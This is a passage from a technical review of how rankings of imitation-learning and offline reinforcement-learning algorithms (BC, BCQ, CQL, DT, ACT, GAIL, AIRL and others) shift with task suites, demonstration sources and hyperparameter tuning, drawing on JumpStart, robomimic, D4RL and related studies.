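Freire and colleagues concede that their tasks are less realistic than other benchmarks and compare them to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. The case for such tests is strongest for termination bias, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already found on simulated robots. For the other tasks, the link to larger problems is more speculative. Demonstrations were also unusually plentiful. BC received 500,000 steps from an optimal expert, so its success on NoisyObs may not carry over to a robot with a few recorded attempts. Nobody tuned the implementations, so some failures may come from poor settings. One implementation of AIRL was close to the expert on Parabola and another was worse than random, so the failure can't be due to the algorithm alone.

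A practitioner still has to choose an algorithm. Hooker accepted this and thought benchmarks appropriate for developing finished products, though not for research. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, also see value in competitions for choosing algorithms, though they acknowledge that these can encourage overfitting. A conditional result helps only someone who knows which condition applies. Someone training a robot arm to reach an object as fast as possible knows that success ends the episode, which is enough to rule out GAIL with the positive formula but not to choose between BC and AIRL. To make that choice, the practitioner needs either a ranking on similar tasks or a rule that recommends an algorithm from measurable properties of the data.

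DERAIL's main weakness in explaining rankings is that some of its explanations came after the results. Freire and colleagues suggested that BC failed on Parabola and Sort because it generalises poorly. But BC matched the expert on ProcGoal, which also requires generalisation. They suggested that ProcGoal's discrete grid squares and moves might make generalising easier. That may be right, but they can't use the same three results both to form the explanation and to confirm it. A test following Hooker's method would use a ProcGoal with continuous positions and a Parabola with discrete ones, and predict BC's scores before running either.

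They came closer to a real prediction with the preference method. They suspected that it compared too narrow a range of behaviour, so they made the policy act at random 10% of the time while it generated clips. Scores on Branching rose, as they had hoped, and scores on the other tasks were similar or better. A second change, a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, also helped on Branching but did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal. These results support the diagnosis, but the changes were tested on the same tasks that prompted them, so someone would have to repeat the test on other tasks to rule out overfitting to DERAIL.

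The tasks are still available in the *seals* library, and its *Diagnostic Tasks* lists all nine kinds. Gleave and colleagues' 2022 results come from the library's altered robot tasks, where the robot would learn nothing from a constant positive reward. GAIL still matched the expert and beat BC on Hopper, so termination bias can't explain its success there.

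## How far the winner depends on the tasks and data chosen

DERAIL's tasks reverse rankings by design, so they can't show how often rankings reverse on the suites researchers normally use. That frequency is the first question on which the three views make different predictions. If rankings are robust, swapping one reasonable set of tasks for another should seldom change the winner. If researchers fit methods to shared tests, methods should do best on the suites they were developed on. If there is no single ranking, the winner should change often, and properties of the tasks and data should predict which method wins.

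### The JumpStart comparison

The largest test so far is JumpStart, for which Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. Half of the datasets record continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces at a robot's joints, and half record Atari games, where an action is one of a few buttons. The continuous-control data come from Minari, an open library that includes remade versions of the D4RL datasets. The team collected the Atari data with Minari's scripts.

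| Algorithm | How it learns |
|---|---|
| BC | Copies the recorded actions |
| BCP | Copies only the recordings with the highest returns |
| ACT | Copies short sequences of actions instead of single ones |
| VQ-BeT, Diffusion Policy | Copy data in which the same situation can have several good responses |
| Decision Transformer (DT) | Predicts the next action from recent history and a requested return |
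| BCQ | Estimates future reward, considering only actions close to the recorded ones |
| CQL | Estimates future reward, keeping estimates low for unfamiliar actions |
| IQL, ReBRAC | Estimate future reward, with other safeguards against unfamiliar actions |

Only BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and DT ran on the Atari games. For most algorithms, the team tried 200 hyperparameter settings on each dataset, and they tested every policy for 100 episodes. An algorithm's score on a dataset was the average normalised score of its best quarter of settings, where 1 matches the average recording. The team combined these scores across datasets using the interquartile mean (IQM) and the optimality gap. To check the ranking, they retrained one good setting per dataset with five new seeds. The new and original continuous-control rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.94 by the IQM and 0.83 by the optimality gap, so random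 seeds explain little of what follows.

ACT came first on the 57 continuous-control datasets by both measures, and BCP came first on Atari.

### How often a smaller suite picks another winner

Omi and colleagues then asked what a researcher with fewer datasets would have concluded. From the 57 continuous-control datasets, they drew 2,000 random subsets each of 10, 12, 15 and 20 datasets, and ranked the algorithms again on each subset. An algorithm other than ACT came first by both measures in 15% to 25% of these subsets, and in about 10% of subsets of 25 datasets.

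Those percentages understate how often two separate suites would disagree, because each subset is part of the suite it is compared with. A subset of all 57 datasets would agree perfectly by construction. A simple model gives a rough correction. Suppose ACT has one serious rival, and let $\delta$ be its average lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead from one dataset to the next. If a researcher averages the scores on $n$ of the $N$ datasets, the probability that the rival comes out ahead is about

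$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\delta\sqrt{\frac{n(N-1)}{N-n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.2$, the model comes within about two percentage points of every observed figure. For a new suite drawn from the same wide range of tasks, the probability becomes $p = \Phi(-\delta\sqrt{n})$, and two such suites name different winners with probability $2p(1-p)$:

| Datasets | Other winner, observed | Other winner, model | Two separate suites disagree, model |
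|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% | 25% | 39% |
| 12 | 23.8% | 22% | 37% |
| 15 | 20.8% | 19% | 34% |
| 20 | 15.45% | 14% | 30% |
| 25 | about 10% | 9% | 27% |

The last column assumes that ACT's lead on these 57 datasets is typical and that both suites sample the same tasks. Suites from different laboratories usually sample different tasks, so they could disagree more often. The good fit means that ordinary sampling variation is enough to explain the subset results. When $\delta$ is 0.2, the spread of the lead across datasets is five times its average size, so a dozen datasets are often too few to show which of the two is better.

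Omi and colleagues searched their 8,000 random subsets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. They found a subset of 12 datasets that ranked ACT clearly first, one of 10 that did so for DT, and another of 12 for BCQ, in each case by both measures. These subsets are not unusually small, since the original paper on DT used 12 continuous-control datasets. A researcher could therefore easily pick a suite that favours a particular method, though the search does not show that anyone has done so.

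Rankings can be unstable even with many more datasets. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven programs that look for unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments, usually drawing 100 datasets at random from 690 for each comparison. Over 1,016 comparisons, five of the seven each came first more than 10% of the time. The choice of datasets and of hyperparameters moved the ranks most, while random seeds hardly mattered. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, which few robotics laboratories could manage, given the resources Omi's team needed for 114.

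The seven programs were close competitors, with average ranks from 3.37 to 4.88, and some of the comparisons varied the settings as well as the data, so the 10% isn't comparable with JumpStart's figures. Changing the datasets can easily reorder good methods, but it seldom makes a bad one win. One of the two weakest programs came first once in the 1,016 comparisons, and the other never did.

### Which changes of winner are near-ties

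A change of winner matters little if the two methods were almost equal. JumpStart's results by task collection include both near-ties and very wide gaps. These are the leaders by IQM, with the scores of four algorithms:

| Collection | Datasets | Leader | BC | BCP | BCQ | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (mostly moving robots) | 28 | IQL | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 12 | DT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
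| PointMaze (steering a ball) | 8 | BCQ | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | ACT | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Kitchen | 3 | ACT | 1.74 | 1.69 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| Atari | 52 | BCP | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | not run |

(The team left out five Atari games, mostly because the recorded policy had earned almost nothing.)

MuJoCo supplies almost half of the continuous-control datasets. On it, BC, BCP, BCQ, DT, ReBRAC, ACT and VQ-BeT all have an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035, with 95% intervals of about ±0.03 to ±0.05. Most of these datasets record a single trained policy that behaves consistently, so almost any method can copy it. On one pole-balancing dataset, at least six of the ten algorithms score exactly 1.000. IQL's first place on MuJoCo is therefore weak evidence that it is the better algorithm, and ACT comes first there by the optimality gap.

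The two summary measures, the optimality gap and the IQM, also hide the largest differences in the collection because neither gives extra credit for extreme scores. On a pole-balancing dataset recorded from a half-trained policy, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all score 11.13, while ACT scores 1.50. Learning from rewards let the first three far outperform the policy that produced the data. ACT's overall win therefore mainly reflects how reliably it matches the recorded behaviour. A user with poor data and good reward labels might care more about improving on that behaviour.

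Other reversals are too large to be near-ties. On the hardest AntMaze dataset, where starting points and goals vary widely, ACT scores 0.80, ReBRAC 0.46 and BCQ 0.29. On Kitchen, BCQ gets less than a tenth of ACT's score. But BCQ beats ACT on six of the eight PointMaze datasets, although both score poorly on most of them.

CQL comes last in continuous control but third of five on Atari, where its IQM of 0.91 is above DT's 0.84 and far above BCQ's 0.05. Omi and colleagues suspected a fault in their implementation of CQL, so they also ran the original code on the continuous-control data and got similar results. CQL and BCQ need different versions for choosing buttons and for setting joint forces, so some of the reversal may come from these versions rather than from the tasks.

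### Who or what produced the demonstrations

Omi and colleagues also grouped the 57 datasets by the source of their expert recordings. They ranked the algorithms within each of the five groups and compared the rankings for every pair of groups. The average tau was 0.16 by the optimality gap and 0.17 by the IQM. It was about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes, and they concluded that rankings transfer unusually poorly between sources.

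The difference between the two taus is small. Ten algorithms make 45 pairs, of which two groups order about 26 alike at a tau of 0.17 and about 28 at 0.26. If five rankings of ten algorithms were unrelated, the average of their ten pairwise taus would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a gap of 0.09 is weak evidence. The low agreement between random groups is a more secure finding, and it suggests that a ranking based on a handful of datasets is unreliable.

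The sources also largely coincide with particular tasks:

| Expert source | Datasets | Where they come from | Leader by IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | All of MuJoCo, 4 from Adroit | IQL |
| Scripts | 8 | All of PointMaze | BCQ |
| People | 7 | All of Kitchen, 4 from Adroit | ACT |
| A planner with a trained policy | 6 | All of AntMaze | ACT |
| Cloned policies, mixed with their training data | 4 | Adroit | DT |

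BCQ's lead on scripted data is the same result as its lead on PointMaze. Nobody can tell from it whether the script or the maze suited BCQ. Only Adroit has recordings of the same tasks from several sources, and its published scores allow a cleaner comparison. These are the scores of four algorithms on opening a door and on turning a pen:

| Task | Source | BCP | BCQ | DT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
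| Door | People | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Door | Cloned | 0.71 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Door | Trained policy | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Pen | People | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Pen | Cloned | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Pen | Trained policy | 2.54 | 2.59 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

The source of the demonstrations can reverse a ranking on the same task, but it doesn't always. On the door task, ACT is far ahead with human demonstrations and last with cloned ones, and the tau between the two rankings is −0.33. This is likely because the cloned dataset mixes good recordings with the failures of an imperfect copy. DT can be conditioned on a high return and BCP can discard the failures, but ACT copies everything. With a trained policy's recordings, the four methods are practically tied. On the pen task, the order barely changes between human and cloned data (tau 0.67). The human datasets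 also have only 25 demonstrations each, which may favour some methods regardless of who the demonstrator is.

### Human and machine demonstrations in robomimic

An older study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), gives better evidence about human data. It includes three kinds of data for two of the tasks in *robomimic*, a suite of tasks for robot arms. The machine-generated data came from a policy at various stages of training, so it mixed good and bad attempts. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations by remote control, and six operators of varying skill gave another 300.

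The team compared six algorithms. Besides BC, BCQ and CQL, they included BC-RNN, which takes the recent past into account, and HBC and IRIS, which first choose a short-term goal and then the actions to reach it. On the task of moving a can into a bin, the success rates, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Demonstrations | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | HBC | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 48.0 |
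| One experienced operator | 95.3 | 100 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Six operators | 86.0 | 100 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| The two least skilled of the six | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 | 4.0 | 78.7 | 77.3 |

BCQ ranks first on machine-made data but fifth on both of the full human datasets. The rank correlation (tau) between the machine-made and six-operator rankings is 0.20. No two algorithms swap places between the two full human datasets, though three tie at 100% on one of them. The reversal is real, because the gaps between algorithms are much wider than the differences between seeds.

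BCQ remains fifth when all the demonstrations come from the two least skilled operators, as the last row of the table shows. This suggests that its higher rank on machine-made data, which are of mixed quality, isn't due to handling poor demonstrations better than the other algorithms do. The two operators' demonstrations were slow and clumsy rather than failures, so Mandlekar and colleagues also built a dataset in which a person succeeded once and failed once from each of 100 starting positions. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time and CQL 6%, compared with 64% for BC, even though BCQ and CQL can use rewards to tell the two attempts apart, while BC copies both alike.

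Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that human actions depend on more than the current situation, for example on what the person did a moment earlier. That fits BC-RNN's strong results on human data, but it doesn't fully explain why BCQ does so badly. Rankings of adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL also differ between synthetic and human demonstrations, according to a study by Manu Orsini and colleagues that Omi and colleagues cite.

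### The same algorithms on suites from different groups

JumpStart's subsets all share one library and one way of testing, and *robomimic*'s datasets come from a single project. To see whether a ranking survives a change of suite, someone has to run the same algorithms on suites that different groups built. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, did this with three algorithms on D4RL and *robomimic*, using five seeds. They also tested what happened when the algorithms got all of the reward at the end of an episode instead of a little at every step. On D4RL, they did this by moving each recording's total reward to its last step, leaving the recorded actions unchanged:

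| Data | CQL | DT | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running, reward at every step | 83.6 | 77.5 | 38.7 |
| D4RL walking and running, reward at the end | 40.8 | 76.6 | 38.7 |
| *robomimic* machine-made, reward at every step | 35.2 | 89.6 | 57.2 |
| *robomimic* machine-made, reward at the end | 30.0 | 88.2 | 57.2 |
| *robomimic*, one experienced operator | 45.6 | 83.1 | 91.3 |

(The D4RL figures are normalised scores times 100, and the *robomimic* figures are success rates.)

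When rewards are given at every step, CQL ranks first on D4RL but last on *robomimic*, and tau between the two rankings is −0.33. CQL leads DT by 6 points on D4RL, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the two are not nearly tied there. BC did best on all eight datasets of human demonstrations that Bhargava and colleagues tried.

The D4RL rows are close to the controlled experiment that Hooker wanted, because only the timing of the reward changed in the data. Delaying the reward halved CQL's score and lowered DT's by less than a point, which changed the winner. Bhargava and colleagues think this is because CQL has to pass information about a late reward back through the episode one step at a time, while DT sees the total return from the start. The delay may also have broken CQL's assumption that the reward depends only on the current situation and action.

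With rewards only at the end, DT won on both suites, but its lead depended on which other methods were compared. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated this comparison and added filtered BC and filtered DT, which are trained only on the best recordings. Filtered BC is essentially JumpStart's BCP. On D4RL, filtered BC averaged 78.2, DT 75.4 and filtered DT 72.9. On *robomimic*, filtered DT succeeded 91% of the time, filtered BC 89% and DT 86%. CQL and ordinary BC were far behind on both suites.

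Those two rankings of five methods are more alike than their tau of 0.4 suggests. Of the three pairs that changed order, two are near-ties among the leading methods and the third is CQL and ordinary BC, the bottom two. The same three methods did well and the same two did poorly on suites from different groups. That division is more useful for choosing a method than the exact order.

Larger collections also show limited agreement. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) analysed published results of seven algorithms on RL Unplugged, an offline suite that isn't part of Minari. On average, the ranking on a single task had a tau of about 0.49 with the overall ranking for 46 Atari games, and about 0.54 for nine simulated control tasks. Agreement was also limited for 32 image models on 19 varied visual tasks, where the average tau was about 0.60 and some tasks had a negative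 tau. Those tasks differ from one another much more than a rebuilt ImageNet test set differs from the original. In optimization, *SELECTOR* (2022) found that statistical comparisons of algorithms on one popular suite were not consistent with those on another.

CQL's results look like the adaptation that the second view predicts. CQL beat DT and BC on D4RL's recordings of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but it scores far below both on most of Minari's datasets for the same robots. On a typical Walker dataset, CQL scores 0.18, compared with 1.06 for DT and 1.07 for BC. A method fitted to D4RL would show such a fall, but IQL and ReBRAC were also developed on D4RL, and neither collapsed on Minari. The fall could also come from differences in the data. Two of the three kinds of D4RL dataset that Bhargava and colleagues used mix recordings of different quality, which hurts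 BC, while each Minari dataset for these robots comes from one policy. CQL may need more varied data than that, so its fall is a reason to test for adaptation but doesn't prove it.

Researchers could learn more by regularly testing new methods on several suites. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), D4RL is still the standard for offline continuous control, though some recent work has added the newer OGBench suite, and papers often use different test procedures. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider comparison, covering 28 common behavioural cloning benchmarks. Pan and colleagues used it to find out why policies that generate actions from random noise often beat those that predict one action directly. They attribute this advantage mainly to the combination of added noise and computing the action in several supervised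 steps. Such an explanation can help on a new task even if the ranking changes.

### Predicting the winner from the data

If the changes of winner follow from properties of the data, it should be possible to predict them. Omi and colleagues trained a program to do this for the 57 continuous-control datasets. It uses features such as the expert source, the length of episodes, the number of observed quantities and the spread of returns, and recommends three of the ten algorithms. To test it, they removed all the datasets from one family of environments, trained the program on the rest and repeated this for each of 30 families. They compared its choices with the three algorithms that had the best average scores on the training datasets:

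| | Best three on average | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the true top three recommended | 41% | 49% |
| Datasets where the winner was among the three | 47% | 63% |
| Score lost by using the best of the three instead of the winner | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| Tau with the true ranking | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The lost score is the most useful of these measures, because missing a winner matters little if it led by only 0.001. The recommender cut the lost score by 0.061, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.130. That supports the third view, since random changes of rank couldn't be predicted. But a tau of 0.40 means the recommender still gets the order wrong for about 13 or 14 of the 45 pairs.

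The test may also have been easier than it appears. The suite has 11 MuJoCo environments, four Adroit tasks and three Kitchen datasets, so many of the 30 families must be mazes counted separately. When the program predicted results for one maze, it could learn from others much like it.

A harder test left out one expert source at a time, so all the PointMaze datasets were left out together, as were all the AntMaze datasets. On the 25 datasets that didn't come entirely from trained policies, the recommender's shortlist included the winner 64% of the time, compared with 32% for the three algorithms that were best on average. A second program that had done equally well on the first test scored only 28%. The team chose the first program as its final recommender partly because it did better on this harder test, so the 64% may be somewhat optimistic. Even at that rate, someone with demonstrations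 from an unfamiliar source would find the best algorithm missing from the shortlist about one time in three.

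## Whether tuning and code explain the changes of rank

Some of these changes of rank may come from uneven tuning and different code rather than from the tasks and data. If that explains most of them, they should largely disappear when every algorithm is implemented and tuned with the same effort.

### What tuning changed in JumpStart

Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies with the results of the original programs for BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC. They changed those programs only enough to load the data and run the tasks, and they followed the algorithm inventors' tuning advice or used the published settings for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets shared by both sets of results, the tuned policies scored much higher, and IQL overtook BCQ by both the IQM and the optimality gap. The tuned policies also ran on different code, so this change in rank reflects the combined effect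 of tuning and code.

BC moved up as well. It often came near the bottom in CORL, an earlier comparison that standardised the code but did little tuning on each dataset. In JumpStart's continuous-control results it is closer to the middle. Omi and colleagues credit tuning, but part of the rise probably comes from the data, because CORL used D4RL, whose mixed-quality recordings put BC at a disadvantage.

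In continuous control, it takes more tuning to rank algorithms reliably than to find a good policy. Most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 of the 200 tuning trials, but agreement with the final ranking grew more slowly. On Atari, the ranking had mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

A small example shows how the number of trials can decide a ranking. Suppose algorithm A scores 0.8 with any settings, while algorithm B scores 1.0 with one setting in ten and 0.2 with the rest. After $n$ random trials, the expected best score for B is

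$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9^n.$$

A ranks first up to 13 trials, and B ranks first from 14 on. Neither ranking is wrong, but each holds only for its own budget. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) deals with this by reporting the expected score of the best of a fixed number of random trials. A researcher who has $N$ scores, sorted from $v_{(1)}$ up to $v_{(N)}$, can estimate that figure for any budget $n$:

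$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset (83% after they removed outliers). This partly reflects how widely they searched, since most learning rates ranged over a factor of 1,000 and many of those values were bound to be bad. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between settings as between seeds. Running extra seeds before finding good settings is therefore a poor use of computing time, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a bad score.

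Tuning was not quite equal even with a budget of 200 trials per algorithm. ACT had six settings to tune, BCQ had 11 and VQ-BeT had 12, and VQ-BeT got only about 155 trials per dataset. The search for CQL, which came last in continuous control, may have been slightly too narrow. Among the best tenth of CQL's trials, 83% had at least one setting near the edge of the allowed range, compared with 79% of all its trials. That difference was the largest for any algorithm, though it is small.

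Omi and colleagues tested six algorithms on 25 environments to see how much performance a researcher without time to tune would lose. The IQM was 0.47 with the software library's default settings. It rose to 0.70 with new defaults, which they derived from the best trials in other environments, and to 0.93 with full tuning. By comparison, DT's lead over filtered BC on the Adroit hand tasks was 0.06. If only one of two methods is tuned, the difference in their scores can therefore easily come from the tuning.

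### Design choices in adversarial imitation

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of the effects of tuning and code in imitation learning. The researchers wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, covering most of the algorithms descended from GAIL, and trained over 500,000 agents. Eight of the ten tasks, five with simulated walking robots and three with the Adroit hand, used demonstrations from trained policies. The other two were hand tasks repeated with human demonstrations.

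Each agent got a random combination of choices. To judge one option, such as a particular reward formula, the team took the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. The chance that 13 random agents all fall below that level is $0.95^{13}$, or about 51%, so the figure is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from 13 trials, and every option is compared at the same tuning budget.

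Some choices that papers often treat as details were among the most important. Rescaling the observations so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered much more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. The discount factor was also among the most important choices. Three algorithms that reuse old experience performed about equally well, and all needed far fewer interactions to learn than PPO, which mostly doesn't reuse it.

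Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, tested GAIL against five other methods on a task where a two-armed robot fits an adapter onto four pegs. They deliberately kept the original GAIL, which trains its policy with TRPO, an algorithm that also doesn't reuse old experience. GAIL's rank in their comparison is therefore weak evidence of how newer adversarial methods would perform there.

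Orsini and colleagues also overturned an earlier finding that came from too little tuning. A previous study, which used a single configuration, had concluded that adversarial methods that reuse experience need a gradient penalty, a constraint that stops the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes in its input. On the same walking robots, Orsini's team got excellent results without any such constraint. Part of the explanation is that an unconstrained discriminator works best with a very low learning rate, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Comparing constraints at a fixed, higher learning rate therefore overstates the benefit of the penalty.

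Neither of AIRL's two changes to the discriminator made learning faster. One had little effect, and the other made results worse, mainly because it worked badly with one of the reinforcement learning algorithms. But this experiment didn't test whether the changes produce a reusable reward, which was their purpose.

### Tuning without a reward

These experiments all judged settings by the true reward, which a real user of imitation learning doesn't have. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who had the true reward could train the policy on it directly.

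Other fields have a milder form of this problem. An image classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs measures what its user cares about. In offline reinforcement learning, users may be unable to try out a policy, but the recorded rewards let them estimate how well it would do. In imitation learning, users have only the demonstrations, and a policy that closely predicts the expert's actions may still fail at the task.

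Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, use two imaginary policies to explain why a policy with a lower average error in predicting the expert's actions can be less successful. One has the lower error because it copies the expert almost perfectly, but it makes a single large mistake that breaks a cup. The other is slightly off throughout but reaches its goal. The average also gives full weight to the steps after the mistake, although the robot would by then be in a situation that the demonstration doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues ranked 12 saved versions of a policy from each training run on eight simulated tasks. The rank correlation between accuracy in predicting held-out actions and success was −0.22 (95% interval −0.62 to 0.20), so accuracy did not reliably identify the better versions. Their own measure, which tolerates small errors and discounts everything after a large one, reached a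 correlation of 0.83. They tested it only for choosing between versions of one policy, not for ranking algorithms.

Hussenot and colleagues tested several substitutes for the true reward on three methods: BC, an adversarial method close to Kostrikov and colleagues' DAC, and PWIL, which rewards the policy for staying close to the demonstrations without training a discriminator. They trained each method with 100 hyperparameter settings and five seeds on nine tasks, then simulated researchers who try 25 of the settings and keep the one that scores best on a given substitute.

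The best substitute for the true reward was the distance between the situations the policy gets into and those in the demonstrations. Using it to choose both the algorithm and its settings gave returns close to the expert's. But on the Adroit tasks, all three methods did much worse when tuned with substitutes than with the true reward, so published scores there can overstate what a user without the true reward would get.

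A substitute measure can also determine the ranking in advance. When the simulated researchers chose among the three methods by how well each predicted the expert's actions, which is what BC is trained to do, they got about BC's score, even on tasks where another method was better.

A user could instead borrow settings from a similar task that does have a reward. Hussenot and colleagues published the score for every pair of tasks, and averaging these by suite gives:

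| Tested on | Settings chosen on | BC | Adversarial | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit (4 tasks) | The same task | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Adroit (4 tasks) | A walking robot | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Walking robots (5 tasks) | The same task | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Walking robots (5 tasks) | An Adroit task | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

(The paper's text says that BC's settings carry over well from Adroit to the walking robots and badly the other way, but its own scores show the opposite.)

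Using settings chosen for a different task badly distorts the margins between algorithms but hardly changes their order within each suite. On Adroit, BC is level with the adversarial method when both use settings chosen for the task, but it leads by 0.50 when both use settings chosen for a walking robot. BC ranks differently in the two suites with either choice of settings.

### Advances that shrank in reruns

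ValueDice, which Kostrikov and two colleagues proposed in 2020, seemed to beat BC even when both had only one recorded demonstration and no access to the environment. This was surprising because, in theory, no method can do much better than BC in the worst case under those conditions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, reran the comparison and noticed that BC did well early in training and then got worse, a sign that it was overfitting its single demonstration. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, BC nearly matched ValueDice and the expert. ValueDice already included a different penalty of this kind and did poorly without it, so the original comparison had protected only ValueDice against overfitting.

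Li and colleagues also found a theoretical reason for the similarity. Without access to the environment, ValueDice learns only from situations in the demonstrations, as BC does. In a simplified case, with a discount factor of zero and few enough situations to list in a table, BC's solution is also optimal for ValueDice.

The tasks in the rerun were too easy to separate the two methods, so it doesn't show that they are equally good in general. On these robots, an action has almost the same result every time, and episodes start from similar positions. A policy that copies one complete demonstration well can therefore stay close to the demonstrated path, and its errors have little chance to compound.

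Another of ValueDice's advantages depended on the form of the demonstrations. With access to the environment and one complete demonstration, it needed fewer interactions than DAC. When Li and colleagues gave both methods ten demonstrations but kept only every 20th step, ValueDice failed and DAC still worked. They suspect that ValueDice lacks a stabilising device that DAC has. Many papers, including the one by Orsini's team, thin out demonstrations to make the tasks harder. Hussenot's team refused to do so because the practice has little practical justification. BC's rank against adversarial methods therefore depends partly on a convention about the data, and tuning would not remove that dependence.

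Other reruns support the same conclusion. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned a range of imitation methods in one setup and mainly advised considering non-adversarial ones. That advice fits PWIL's results on the walking robots but not on Adroit. In offline reinforcement learning, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined 20 low-level choices in three algorithms. By changing such choices in two of them, CQL and CRR, they achieved the best results on D4RL at the time. If code details can produce the best results on a benchmark, then a new method's top score is weak evidence for its main idea.

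Uneven tuning is still common. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026), which tests a new offline method on the OGBench suite, takes the rival methods' scores for three groups of tasks from an earlier paper. It tunes the remaining baselines on one default task per group, trying two values for C51, four for IQL and at most 24 combinations for ReBRAC. Following an earlier paper's procedure makes results easier to compare, and a few well-chosen values can be enough. But all these searches are smaller than the 25 to 50 trials that Omi and colleagues recommend, and even that many trials didn't fully settle JumpStart's continuous-control ranking.

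### What remains when tuning is equal

Several disagreements in rank remain when the algorithms are tuned equally. In the table from Hussenot and colleagues' scores, BC scores 0.19 higher than PWIL on Adroit and 0.33 lower on the walking robots, although each method had the same 100 settings and the researchers chose among them on the task itself. Kang and colleagues ran eight algorithms in one framework on datasets from different sources and still found that success depended heavily on the data and that the choice of dataset had biased earlier conclusions.

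Orsini and colleagues ran a closer test, using the same code and hyperparameter search for human and machine-made demonstrations of the same two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. AIRL's reward formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, worked best with demonstrations from a trained policy, but GAIL's original formula, $-\log(1-D)$, was better with human demonstrations. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with machine-made demonstrations but hurt with human ones.

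One suggested explanation for the reversal is that AIRL's and GAIL's reward formulas penalise unfamiliar behaviour differently. With a perfect discriminator, the penalty for reaching a situation the expert never reached is unlimited under AIRL's formula but limited under GAIL's. The people who gave the demonstrations could stop when they thought they had finished, but the trained policy always had to act for 200 steps, so it often couldn't match the human data exactly. A limited penalty may therefore have worked better. If so, the reversal comes from how the demonstrations were recorded and might not occur with other human data. Two tasks are also too few to support a general rule about human and machine demonstrations.

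The broadest evidence comes from JumpStart, in which Omi and colleagues found the low agreement between expert sources even after tuning every algorithm on every dataset. Uneven tuning therefore can't be the whole explanation. JumpStart doesn't report the agreement for untuned algorithms, so its results don't show how much lower it would have been.

Equal tuning doesn't rule out adaptation to a suite either. A search only adjusts the settings that a method's designers left open, within ranges based partly on earlier experiments. If the designers built a method around features of D4RL's tasks, 200 tuning trials on another suite may not undo that adaptation.

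## Whether rankings carry over to altered tasks and real robots

If methods have adapted to a suite, small changes to its tasks should reveal this, as shifting the test functions revealed centre bias in Kůdela's experiment. Several teams have made such changes to robot tasks, and most emphasise how far the scores fall. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test sets, a fall matters for choosing a method only if some policies lose so much more than others that it changes their ranking.

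### Demonstrations in one setting, tests in others

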